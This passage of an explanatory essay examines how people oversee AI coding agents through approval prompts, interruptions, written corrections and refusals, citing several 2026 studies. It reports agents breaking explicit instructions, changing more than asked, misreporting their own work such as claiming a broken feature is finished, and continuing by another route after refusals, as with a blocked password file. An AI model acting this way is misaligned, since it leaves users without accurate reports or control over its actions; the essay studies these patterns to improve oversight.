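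Reading a prompt carefully also doesn't help much if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players who were looking for threats still missed about a third of them and often blocked safe commands. So an approval can be a mistake even when the person read the prompt.

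### Interruptions and experience

Users can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.)

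Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users toward approving each action. Users who have turned off the prompts can't use them to refuse a command, so some interruptions probably replace refusals.

Longer turns could also explain the rise in interruptions, because they offer more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's study of expertise, each message led to about five actions in sessions with novices and twelve with experts. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, interruptions fell slightly with experience, from about 1 per 100 actions to about 0.75. The comparison is rough, since that study rated how well people knew the task rather than how long they had used the tool.

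An experienced user's interruption is better evidence than a novice's approval, which may be a click on an unread prompt. A novice's refusal also goes against the habit of approving, and it identifies the exact command the person rejected. An interruption is less specific because it may be a response to anything the agent has done recently, as with the robot supervisors who took over after several seconds of poor progress.

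The reasons for interrupting also vary. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and these were the common reasons:

| Reason for interrupting | Share | What it suggests about the agent's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Wrong, or based on incomplete information |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Inefficient, though perhaps heading the right way |
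| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Useful |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | Acceptable so far |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | Possibly right for the original request |

At least 19% of interruptions therefore don't imply that the agent made a mistake. If a learning system penalised every interruption, the agent would learn to avoid helping enough for the user to take over. The system should read what the user writes next before penalising the agent. Anthropic did not break down the reasons by user experience, so the figures can't show whether experienced users interrupt for better reasons than beginners.

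Knowledge of the project may matter more than experience with the agent. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examined how developers responded to agents' code review comments. Core developers made 72% of the rejections that cited an intentional design decision (81 of 112), but only 48% of those that called the suggestion incorrect. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes an analysis by Watanabe and colleagues of 92 code changes that Claude Code proposed and developers rejected. Most were rejected because of the project's circumstances, such as another solution already existing, rather than flaws in the code. A learning system should record such a rejection as a fact about the project, not as a sign of bad code.

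### What developers correct

Developers object in words far more often than they interrupt. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in writing after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. In those messages, users often say what they wanted instead, which a refused command does not show.

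Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find 16,118 such disagreements in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an earlier release of the same data. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of the disagreements, misread what the developer meant in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, for example by claiming that a broken feature was finished. A disagreement could belong to more than one category.

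These corrections differ in how much they reveal about intent. If a developer has asked for a minimal change and the agent rewrites the whole file, the complaint mostly repeats a preference the agent already had in writing, so a learner gains little new information about intent. The agent needs to follow instructions better. If the developer asks for "pagination" and gets a page that scrolls forever, the correction shows which meaning they had in mind. In 44% of the misread requests, the original instruction left out something important.

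Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 27% of episodes, and they could not see when developers fixed code without telling the agent. Baumann and colleagues' data suggest that silent rejection is common, since people deleted about 30% of agent-written code before committing the rest. A system that learned only from the conversation would miss many of these changes, particularly fixes for small bugs that are quicker to correct than to explain.

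The survey by Wu and colleagues supports the earlier calculation that few refusals are due to danger. Developers most often said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. These are percentages of developers, not of interventions, so a reason that many developers gave could still account for few interventions.

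Some objections concern facts the agent could not have known. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, separates messages that correct, reject, interrupt or redirect the agent from messages that add information it could not have had. Anthropic's largest category of interruptions combines missing context with corrections, but a learning system should separate the two.

### One command or a whole approach

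Some permission systems use people's past decisions to predict future ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so they should not count as a lasting preference. If approvals were independent, about 20 would reduce the odds of danger tenfold (0.89 to the power of 20 is about 0.1). But as with the catheter alerts in Singapore, repeated clicks by one user are not independent, so they are much weaker evidence of safety.

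Approvals also depend on where the agent is working. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Someone who lets an agent delete files in a sandbox has not agreed to the same command on a company's live server. A learning system should therefore store the environment with each approval and not apply that approval elsewhere.

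Refusals are stronger evidence, but their scope is often unclear. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the programmer could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set. If an agent isn't allowed to open a file of passwords, it could look for the password elsewhere or give up on every method that needs one, and a bare "no" is consistent with both. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach, so that the learner doesn't have to guess which they meant.
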